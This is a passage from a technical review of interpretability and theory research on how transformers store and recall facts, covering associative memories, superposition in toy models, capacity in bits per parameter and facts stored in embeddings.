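The noise reaches 1 when N equals d², but the memory fails at a smaller N because the right value has to score higher than all N wrong ones. This lowers the capacity by a logarithmic factor. With d = 1,000, we can expect every lookup to succeed with up to roughly 13,000 stored pairs, compared with 1,000 if the keys had to be exactly perpendicular.

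Most of what this memory returns is noise. With 10,000 pairs, the output vector has a length of about 3.3, of which the right value contributes a component of length 1. The lookup works because it only has to choose from a fixed list of candidates. In a transformer, the noise would go into the residual stream along with the answer, and later layers would have to work despite it.

Facts that share an answer cause more noise. Suppose 1,000 of the stored people play basketball and we look up a baseball player. All 1,000 facts have the same value vector, so each changes the score of "basketball" by its full key overlap, about 0.03, rather than by that overlap times a small value overlap. Together they produce noise of about 1, as large as the right answer's score.

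### Storage in proportion to parameters

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) starts from the random matrix and proves that, as long as every key has a different value, the number of associations the matrix can store is proportional to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves the same for an MLP layer, whose capacity depends on the number of neurons times the number of stream dimensions. In this construction, the neurons in effect raise the overlap between keys to a higher power, so each stored fact disturbs the others much less. For example, an overlap of 0.03 falls below 0.00003 when cubed.

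Nichani and colleagues then considered a whole transformer with one layer. Its input is a string of irrelevant tokens with one subject and one relation hidden among them, and it has to output the matching answer. They found two ways to build a model that does this.

In one construction, attention finds the subject and the relation and copies both to the last position, where the MLP maps their sum to the answer. The other construction has no MLP. Its heads' OV matrices map the subject to all of its attributes and the relation to all of its possible answers. For example, "Michael Jordan" would raise the scores of basketball and Brooklyn, and "plays" would raise the scores of basketball and football, so only basketball's score would be raised by both. This works only if no two relations share an answer.

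The researchers also trained one-layer models of many shapes and looked for the largest set of facts each could learn with 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. More attention parameters could make up for fewer MLP parameters, as long as attention stayed large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. Capacity alone is therefore no reason to expect facts to be stored in MLP layers. If large models do store them mainly there, there must be another reason, such as the larger share of parameters in those layers or the way training proceeds.

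### MLP layers built to hold facts

Nichani and colleagues' MLP is close to the best possible only if we ignore large powers of logarithms. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, designed one that needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters. It maps each key to a short code, whose length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible values, and a final matrix expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right value. Storing a full value vector for every fact would instead take about d parameters per fact.

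Dugan and colleagues also tested whether a transformer could use such an MLP. They froze it, placed it in a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the model on strings of meaningless tokens that contained one key. The model had to output the corresponding value at the end. To check whether the attention layer had memorised the facts during training, they replaced the MLP with one that stored a different set of facts. The transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy.

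To get this result, they had to give the transformer and the MLP the same embeddings, remove the residual connections, freeze the normalisation step before the MLP, and fix the attention layer's value and output matrices so that it copied vectors unchanged. Without residual connections there is no residual stream, and a head that copies vectors unchanged can't store associations itself. The experiment is good evidence that attention can learn to look things up in a separate store, but much weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, where facts can also be stored in attention weights and the MLP's output is added to everything else in the stream.

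Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe, which brings the MLP back to the associative memory above. "Hebbian" refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Their MLP has the form

MLP(x) = B (Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. A and G are random. If we write φ(k) for Ak ⊙ Gk, the last matrix is

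B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + v_F φ(k_F)ᵀ

This is W again, except that each key first passes through a random layer of m neurons. For F facts with random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues proved that the right value's lead over any other is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

for some constant C. With m = d, the second term is the √N/d from before, with the logarithm added. A wider MLP therefore stores more facts without a wider stream, and the number of parameters needed grows as F log F, which is the best possible rate.

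Real keys and values are not random. Michael Jordan's key probably resembles those of other basketball players, and the guarantee weakens as keys or values get closer together. Garcia and colleagues also proved that almost any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind, after a correction for correlations between its neurons. This result is an algebraic identity about the MLP's own inputs and outputs, so, like the key-value formula for MLP layers, it doesn't show that a trained layer has stored facts.

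A transformer can also fail to use a fact it has stored. Attention gives the MLP a slightly inexact copy of the key, and the error grows with the number of distracting tokens in the text. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP could return every right answer when given exact keys, while the transformer around it still made mistakes. The transformer became as accurate as the MLP only once the right values scored clearly higher than the wrong ones. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off when they spread out the embeddings. The MLP could fit more facts, but transformers retrieved a smaller share of the facts it held.

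### Whether training finds such solutions

A capacity theorem shows that suitable weights exist and how many are needed, but not that training will find them. There is some evidence that it could. Nichani and colleagues note that a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, produces the matrix W if the training objective is simple enough. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights already represents the AND of every pair of features, so training would only have to learn to read them. They point out that a probe may therefore find a feature that the network never uses.

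The evidence from small trained networks is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their mechanisms in toy networks after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small model on the all-pairs AND problem, but the model had so many parameters that it was far from the theoretical limits.

Learning to use an existing memory may be much easier than building one. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) gave a one-layer model a ready-made MLP memory and trained only its attention. The model saw examples such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England" and had to infer the relation before looking up the answer for Marie Curie. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. Their memory avoids interference by using perpendicular embeddings, but it takes three neurons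 for every possible pairing of a subject with an answer, or 3 million for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers.

Trained MLPs also store facts more efficiently than the constructions. In Garcia and colleagues' tests, their best closed-form MLP needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as one trained by gradient descent to store the same facts. For both, the parameter count grew at about the same rate as the number of facts, and researchers who trained language models on invented facts have measured similar scaling. But any efficient storage method would scale this way, so we can't infer from the scaling whether a trained model uses a sum of overlapping key-value pairs or something else.

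## Superposition in small models trained on artificial features

In a large model, it is difficult to check whether ordinary training produces overlapping directions, because nobody has a list of the model's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) avoids this problem by training very small networks on features that the researchers made up.

### The toy model

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Features vary independently of one another. The model compresses the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original:

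h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i in the smaller space. The model reads each feature back along the same direction, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

loss = sum over i of I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The numbers have no meaning, but we can think of one as representing, say, whether a token refers to a particular famous person. The m-dimensional space plays the part of the residual stream.

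Without the ReLU, the model is linear and overlap never pays. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, Elhage's team write the loss in that case as roughly

sum over i of I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second grows when their directions overlap. Once a linear model has used all m dimensions, representing another feature always increases the second sum at least as much as it reduces the first. The model therefore represents the m most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest.

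### Five features in two dimensions

With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained models to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions:

| Sparsity | Inputs with two or more active features | What the trained model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Represents the two most important features at right angles and drops three |
| 80% | 26% | Represents four features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth |
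| 90% | 8% | Represents all five as a pentagon |

In an opposite pair, one feature points along (1, 0) and the other along (−1, 0). If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, its reading is 0.8 and the other's is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. Both readings are exact, although the two features share a dimension. If the second feature is also active, with strength 0.5, the two partly cancel. The readings are then 0.3 and 0, each wrong by 0.5.

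The pentagon has some interference even when a single feature is active. At full strength, a feature produces false readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the positive ones. Training makes the bias slightly negative, which reduces the remaining false readings. This also lowers the true reading, so training lengthens the vectors to compensate.

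### When overlap pays

Whether it is worthwhile for two equally important features to share one dimension depends on p, the probability that a feature is active. If the model drops one feature and always outputs its average value, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If the model puts the features in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected total squared error is p²/3.

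| Probability that a feature is active | Error from dropping one | Error from sharing the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better when features appear with a probability below about 0.57, and its advantage grows as they get rarer. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use the same comparison to prove that when features are independent and rare enough, a model without superposition is never optimal, because adding one more feature opposite an existing one always improves it.

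Elhage and colleagues call the switch between dropping and sharing a phase change. The error of each option varies smoothly with p, but where the two error curves cross, the better option changes and the second feature's vector jumps from length 0 to length 1. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries close to the ones this kind of calculation predicts. By the arithmetic above, if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it is worth including only if the features are active less than about 16% of the time.

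In larger models the change is abrupt for each feature but gradual overall. Guo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. Narrow models split these identical features into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and the other with vectors of almost zero length. The share of features represented rose continuously with width until it reached 100%. Even the narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions.

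The width a model needs to give every feature a direction grows roughly as k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. For a million features with 40 active, that is about 400 dimensions, times a constant that depends on how much the features' strengths vary. When some features are more common than others, the rarest are the last to get directions as width increases. If language models behave the same way, a narrow one would lose directions for obscure people before those for famous people.

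### Regular shapes and shared neurons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, the directions the model learns for them form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions clustered at values including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. A triangle fits three features into two dimensions, so each feature gets 2/3 of a dimension. Separate shapes occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only with others in the same shape.

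The researchers compare this to the Thomson problem, the physics problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. They thought some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly a quirk of the toy model. The shapes are also fragile. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon much rarer than the others, training dropped that feature and left the other four in two opposite pairs.

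Another version of the model had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 input features, which could be positive or negative, using 40 neurons. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were dense, each neuron responded to only one feature. When they were sparse enough, the model handled more features than it had neurons, with some error, and many neurons became polysemantic.

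Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others. Such a neuron could seem to respond to only one feature if judged by the passages that activate it most strongly, like the ones Geva's group used.

### Features that occur together

The calculations above assume that features are sparse and independent, and that the experimenter knows what they are. Features of language are not independent. For example, "basketball" and "NBA" often occur together.

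Elhage and colleagues trained models on features with simple correlations. When a model had room, it placed features that occurred together at right angles to each other. With less room it placed them side by side, and with still less it merged them into one direction representing their average. It tended to place features that never occurred together opposite each other, where their overlap does no harm.

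Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial inputs with real word statistics. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia text, and the model had to compress and reconstruct that list. Much of the interference was useful. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped the model reconstruct the other. The months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August.

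The clearest case is "Beatles". The model hardly reconstructed the word when it appeared alone, but did much better in a real passage, because related words such as the band members' surnames added to the reading for "Beatles". The reconstruction was better in context than in isolation for 81% of the test passages containing the word. A negative bias and the ReLU limited false readings when the related words appeared without "Beatles".

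The overlap between "Beatles" and its members' surnames is a stored association, even though the model was trained only to compress. This complicates the distinction between representing features and storing links between them. But the overlap is much less than a fact, because it doesn't show how the two are related, such as whether someone was a member of the Beatles or wrote a book about them. A strong reading for "Beatles" may also be partly a guess from the surrounding words.

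The effect depends on how the model is trained. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, words with related meanings clustered together when the model had 200 dimensions, and less so with 800. The clusters came back when the researchers added weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small. If each of 10,000 words has a vector of length 1, the squared weights add up to 10,000, but in a model that uses only shared patterns in the data, the total need not exceed the number of dimensions.

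Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared toy models trained separately on the same kind of data, with six classes in two dimensions. The similarity between their arrangements averaged 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.92 for inputs with correlations across the whole set. But correlations can cause errors in the tools researchers use to find features. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a sparse autoencoder that allowed too few active features mixed correlated ones together.

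### Superposition across attention heads

A skip-trigram is a pattern in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next, such as "keep … in mind" or "keep … at bay". One head can't handle both of these without also promoting "in bay", as described earlier, but two heads could handle one each.

Researchers at Anthropic designed a task with more such patterns than heads, all sharing the same earlier token, so the model couldn't give each pattern its own head. At first they thought the task involved superposition across heads, but a simpler version with two heads made them doubt this. One head raised the score of the answer, and the other cancelled that increase whenever the shared earlier token was missing. Since each head had a distinct job, the researchers decided that this looked more like building a complex pattern out of two simple ones.

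Jermyn and colleagues later looked for the effect in an 18-layer transformer, using the two substitute attention layers described earlier. The version with features tied to single heads did worse, but a less flexible substitute usually does, whether or not the original heads share work. The single-head features also made less sense and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated, which is perhaps stronger evidence that the heads share work.

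The team also found signs of sharing between layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with two trained on the layers separately. At the same error, the joint version used about half as many active features. But these methods take the attention pattern as given, so they can describe what heads move but not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. The team regard this as the main unsolved problem.

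### Weights that exist by accident

If features share a narrow stream, strengthening the connection from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" also connects any features whose directions overlap with those two. An *interference weight* is a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model had 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using more interpretable features, and kept a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then multiplied out the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

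Each weight has two scores. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. *Helpfulness* is how much the prediction error rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. A weight can be large but ineffective if other paths always override its effect.

For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest weight favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

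The great majority of the most effective weights in the model were helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the error by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would mean well over 100 million in the full model. Many of these effects were tiny or uncertain, but even a strict count leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret.

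The "utions" weight is good evidence that interference occurs outside toy data, because it connects one token directly to another and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features. Some of the harmful weights may be due to incomplete training rather than interference, since the model's error was still falling when training stopped. A large virtual weight from a subject to an attribute therefore isn't enough to show that the model has stored a fact. We also need to know whether the weight affects what the model predicts.

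### From toy models to language models

The toy model shows when superposition helps a network that must reconstruct every feature it receives. A language model only has to predict the next token, and no one chose its features or set how often they occur. To check whether the toy model's results apply to language models, researchers can derive a prediction from the toy model and test it on real ones.

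Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a toy model to study scaling laws, the regular patterns in how error falls as models get larger. They varied how common each feature was and adjusted weight decay to control how many features the model represented. When it represented only the most common features, the error came mostly from the ones it left out, so the rate of improvement with width depended on how quickly feature frequencies fell off. When it represented all of them, the error came from overlaps between features. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width should halve the error. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

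They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted the part of the error that doesn't depend on model size, the rest fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. The toy model predicts an exponent of −1.

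That is fairly close, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Wider models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement must come from better processing in those layers. They suggest that the error from limited processing shrinks at about the same rate as the error from overlaps, but they didn't measure the two separately. They also cite an earlier theory that derives the same 1/m from averaging out noise among parameters that do the same job, although they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need.

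The test also uses features that the researchers picked, and they set how rare and how independent those features were. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't give every token its own perpendicular direction, so some overlap in the unembedding is unavoidable. A feature for the person Michael Jordan is different, because he isn't a token and the architecture doesn't reserve a row for him. Whether training gives him a direction of his own, and how much it overlaps with others, depends on how rare and how independent the model's internal features are.

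## Small models trained on invented facts

Nobody knows how many times the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball appears in a large language model's training data, or in what words. When the model answers a question about him, it may be drawing on his biography, or on a trivia site that had the same question and answer. To remove this uncertainty, researchers train small models from scratch on facts about invented people, so they know every sentence in the training data and how often each fact appears. If they also pick the facts at random, the model can't infer one fact from another, and the researchers can calculate exactly how much information it has to learn.

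### Memorising a sentence and learning a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program turned these attributes into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies and then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as which city someone was born in. They tested it on the same questions about the other half.

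With only one biography per person and the attributes always in the same order, the model learned the biographies almost word for word. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times failed as well. More varied text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
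|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five orders of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in a biography. In the model trained on single, fixed-order biographies, a probe applied just after the name predicted the employer about 2% of the time. Accuracy stayed low until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five varied biographies, probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name was complete.

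The first model had apparently linked the employer to everything before it in the biography. It had learned something like "the person born on this date in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help answer a question that gives only a name. So the lookup at the last subject token, central to the standard account, depends on the training text as well as the architecture.

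A model may recall facts about a rarely described person better if it also trains on text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 invented "celebrities" to the training data, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy for the people with one shuffled biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies stayed the same. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach such facts to names, and then to have done the same for everyone else.

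Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a second *Physics of Language Models* paper, tested what else such models could do with the facts they had learned. A model that gave everyone's birth month correctly couldn't learn to say whether the month was even or odd unless it wrote the month first. Models also scored close to 0% when they had to name a person from a list of attributes, unless the training text presented the facts in that order. A correct answer to "When was Anya born?" is therefore evidence of a link from the name to the date, but not from the date to the name.

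### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a third *Physics of Language Models* paper, measured how many such facts fit in a model. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, to pick one university out of 300. A person's attributes total 47.6 bits. In a population of 100,000, each name adds about 10.6 bits, because the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use. The whole population contains about 5.8 million bits. The paper subtracts any uncertainty left in the model's answers from this total.

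Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. At about 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the 100,000 people requires a model with about 2.9 million parameters. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain.

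That estimate assumes ideal training data. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was junk, and capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of the useful text, capacity fell by only a factor of 2.

Models with no MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact. This is the most relevant result for the third claim, that MLP layers store facts. After only 100 presentations, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. MLP layers may therefore help a model learn facts quickly but not be necessary for storing them.

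Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string using the model's predictions. The number of bits saved was the amount the model had memorised. As they increased the number of strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off.

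Part of the difference probably comes from the task. In Morris's experiment, a string always appears in the same form, so the model can use every preceding token as a cue. In the biographies, the model has to link a name to an attribute across sentences whose wording varies. It also has to learn the sentence templates, which takes up parameters but doesn't count as knowledge in Allen-Zhu and Li's calculation.

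The amount of repetition may matter too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so a model with a dataset of a million strings trained on each about 2,000 times. With 8 million strings, each was repeated far less often, and one model had memorised only 1.98 million bits by the end of training, compared with about 3.6 million for smaller datasets. The researchers expected the total to keep rising. Numerical precision matters much less, since training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

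No experiment has varied the task and the repetition separately, so we don't know how much each contributes. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower estimate from their models' prediction errors, although Morris and colleagues attribute it to quantisation, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li tested quantisation separately. Rounding to 8 bits per weight made almost no difference, while rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

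*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual capacity to estimate the sizes of closed models, combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The 2-bit figure seems more relevant for estimating model size, because it measures facts that a model can recall in different wordings. Even 2 bits is probably too high for facts that the model rarely saw.

### How recall develops during training

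In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues followed an eight-layer model as it learned invented biographies. They tested its knowledge of each person with sentence templates it hadn't seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each city was as a birthplace. Its performance then stayed for a long time at exactly the level achievable with these statistics alone. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

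Zucchet and colleagues suspected that attention was developing during the plateau. To test this, they saved copies of a model at different stages of training. They trained other models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with those of a saved copy. Models given patterns from after the plateau showed no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because they weighted the words for the relation heavily and the name too little.

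This is good evidence that the model has to learn which positions to attend to before it can learn facts efficiently. If the position that predicts a birthplace doesn't attend to the person's name, an error in the prediction produces only a weak correction at the name, where the model should store the fact. Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention to the name rose during the plateau, as this explanation predicts.

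The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, perhaps because the model could learn where to attend from the common names. But the model then took longer to learn facts about the people who appeared rarely. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off.

As the model learned real associations, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned it on new people, it forgot much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed. A small MLP with no attention forgot in the same way on a toy task, so the researchers concluded that new facts were mainly overwriting old ones in the MLP layers. The toy task shows that MLPs can forget in this way,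 but it doesn't rule out that changes in other weights, such as the embeddings, also contributed.

### Facts held in the embeddings

The theory of associative memory described earlier assumes random, fixed embeddings, so the links between them have to be stored in other weights. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* what happens if training can also change the embeddings. In their task, each of N subjects has one attribute for each of R relations. All relations use the same N attributes, and each relation pairs them with the subjects at random. The model is given a subject and a relation and has to output the attribute.

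They proved that one layer can do this if the embedding of a subject already contains its answers. The embedding consists of R blocks, one for each relation, and each block holds a code for the subject's attribute. Michael Jordan's would have "basketball" in the block for "plays" and "Brooklyn" in the block for "was born in". More generally, we can write the embedding as a sum,

s = M₁a₁ + M₂a₂ + … + M_R a_R

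where a_r is the vector for the subject's attribute under relation r, and M_r places it in that relation's part of the space. The MLP has to select one term and remove the rest. One simple way is for the relation to add a large negative number to every entry outside its own block, which a ReLU then turns into zero.

This MLP contains no facts about any subject. In the proof, the embedding needs 6R log N + 1 dimensions, and the MLP's width also grows only as R log N. Doubling the number of subjects, N, therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions. The theorem also has a version with no MLP, in which a separate attention head for each relation selects the right block.

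However, every new subject adds a row to the embedding table, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the model has about as many parameters in total as one that stores the facts in its other weights.

To see whether training finds this solution, they trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall of all 16 relations, but the model needed 512 when the embeddings were frozen at random values. In a separate test with eight relations, the dimension required for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when embeddings were learned, and roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when embeddings were frozen and the MLP width was fixed.

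Several tests suggest that the models with learned embeddings worked as the theory describes. For each relation, a linear map could read the right attribute from the embeddings of subjects not used to fit it. This was impossible with frozen random embeddings. When the researchers edited a subject's vector to replace one attribute with another, the model's answer for that relation generally changed to match, and its answers for other relations stayed the same. This editing test is slightly generous, because the researchers tried several versions of each edit and reported the best.

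In the most convincing test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, paired all the subjects with new random attributes, and calculated new subject embeddings from the linear maps, without further training. The frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts. If it had stored the old facts, its accuracy should have been close to chance, as it was for models trained with frozen embeddings.

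A rough count supports this conclusion. With 16 relations there are 65,536 facts, which contain about 690,000 bits. At 128 dimensions, the MLP has about 131,000 weights, so storing all the facts there would take more than 5 bits per weight, well above even Morris's estimate. The embedding table has about 524,000 entries, so storing them there would take only 1.3 bits per entry.

When the embeddings are too small, the attributes in the sum start to interfere with one another. Ravfogel and colleagues classified the errors that resulted:

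| | Learned, 48 dimensions | Frozen, 256 dimensions | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 55% | n/a |
| Errors: right subject, wrong relation | 84% | 39% | 0.37% |
| Errors: attribute of a similar subject | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| Errors: attribute similar to the right one | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.24% |

Most of the learned model's errors gave a different fact about the right subject, like answering "basketball" when asked where Michael Jordan was born. When the model made a mistake, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. But frozen embeddings also produced many errors of this type, so a high rate of them in another model would be weak evidence about how that model stores facts.

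Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to a language model confusing one capital city with another, but the comparison seems poor. Giving the capital of the wrong country is an error about the subject, which the learned model rarely made. An error about the relation, such as answering "basketball" to a question about a birthplace, is probably rare in large models because relations in real language call for different types of answer.

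The theory also covers questions that chain facts together, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer a k-step question without writing out the intermediate answers, the model can store the answers to every possible chain in each subject's embedding, which takes about Rᵏ log N dimensions. With R = 16 relations and k = 4 steps, each subject has 65,536 answers. Alternatively, the model can use an MLP with one layer per step and a width proportional to the total number of facts. A lower bound shows that size requirements of this kind are hard to avoid.

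Writing down the intermediate answers removes most of the difficulty, because each answer's embedding contains the facts needed for the next step. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models with learned embeddings were trained on data that included the intermediate answers. The models that wrote out each step were almost perfect on chains of up to four steps.

### Embeddings that reflect a whole network of facts

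Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had already found facts in learned embeddings, using a different task. They compare two ways to score a link between entities u and v, whose embeddings are Φ(u) and Φ(v):

associative: score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: score = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

In the associative version, the embeddings are arbitrary and the matrix W stores the links between entities. In the geometric version, training arranges the embeddings so that related entities have similar vectors. Two entities can then have similar vectors even if no training example linked them directly.

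Noroozizadeh and colleagues demonstrated this with a graph in which many separate paths start from one central point. They trained a model on every link in the graph. For 75% of the paths, they also trained it to name the first step from the centre when given the far end. It could then do this for the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 points. Under the associative account, the model would have to chain as many as ten lookups without any help on the intermediate ones, which should be extremely hard to learn. But if all the points on a path have similar embeddings, the model only has to find the first step whose embedding best matches the end point's.

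The embeddings showed this structure even in models trained only on individual links, so the questions about paths hadn't caused it. The models also had enough capacity for an associative solution, since the same architecture could fit the links on small graphs with its embeddings frozen. In wide models, the associative solution appeared after two training steps and the geometric one only after about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry in a simpler model to training's tendency to favour broad patterns in the graph, but they leave open why transformers learn it rather than the associative solution.

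Ravfogel's facts are random, so there is no wider pattern for the embeddings to encode. Each embedding compactly records one subject's attributes, and the model needs the MLP to select among them. In Noroozizadeh's graphs, the embeddings also contain information that follows from many facts together. The first arrangement suits a database of unrelated facts, while the second could help a model connect facts or lead it to connect unrelated things.

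### The same accuracy from different mechanisms

In Ravfogel's experiments, one architecture reached 100% accuracy on the same kind of facts whether its embeddings were learned or frozen. With learned embeddings, the embeddings held the facts and the MLP selected among them. With frozen embeddings, the facts had to be in the trained weights elsewhere. Since both models answer correctly, their answers don't show where the facts are stored.

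Experiments that replace one component of a model can distinguish facts stored in the MLP from facts stored in the embeddings. Dugan and colleagues changed a transformer's answers by swapping its ready-made MLP for another. Ravfogel's group changed them by replacing the embeddings and leaving the MLP alone. In both cases, though, the training setup strongly influenced where the model could store the facts.

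Capacity measurements can't settle the question either. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with no MLP layers stored facts about as efficiently as those with them, though Garcia and colleagues use their constructed MLP to explain why language models store facts so efficiently.

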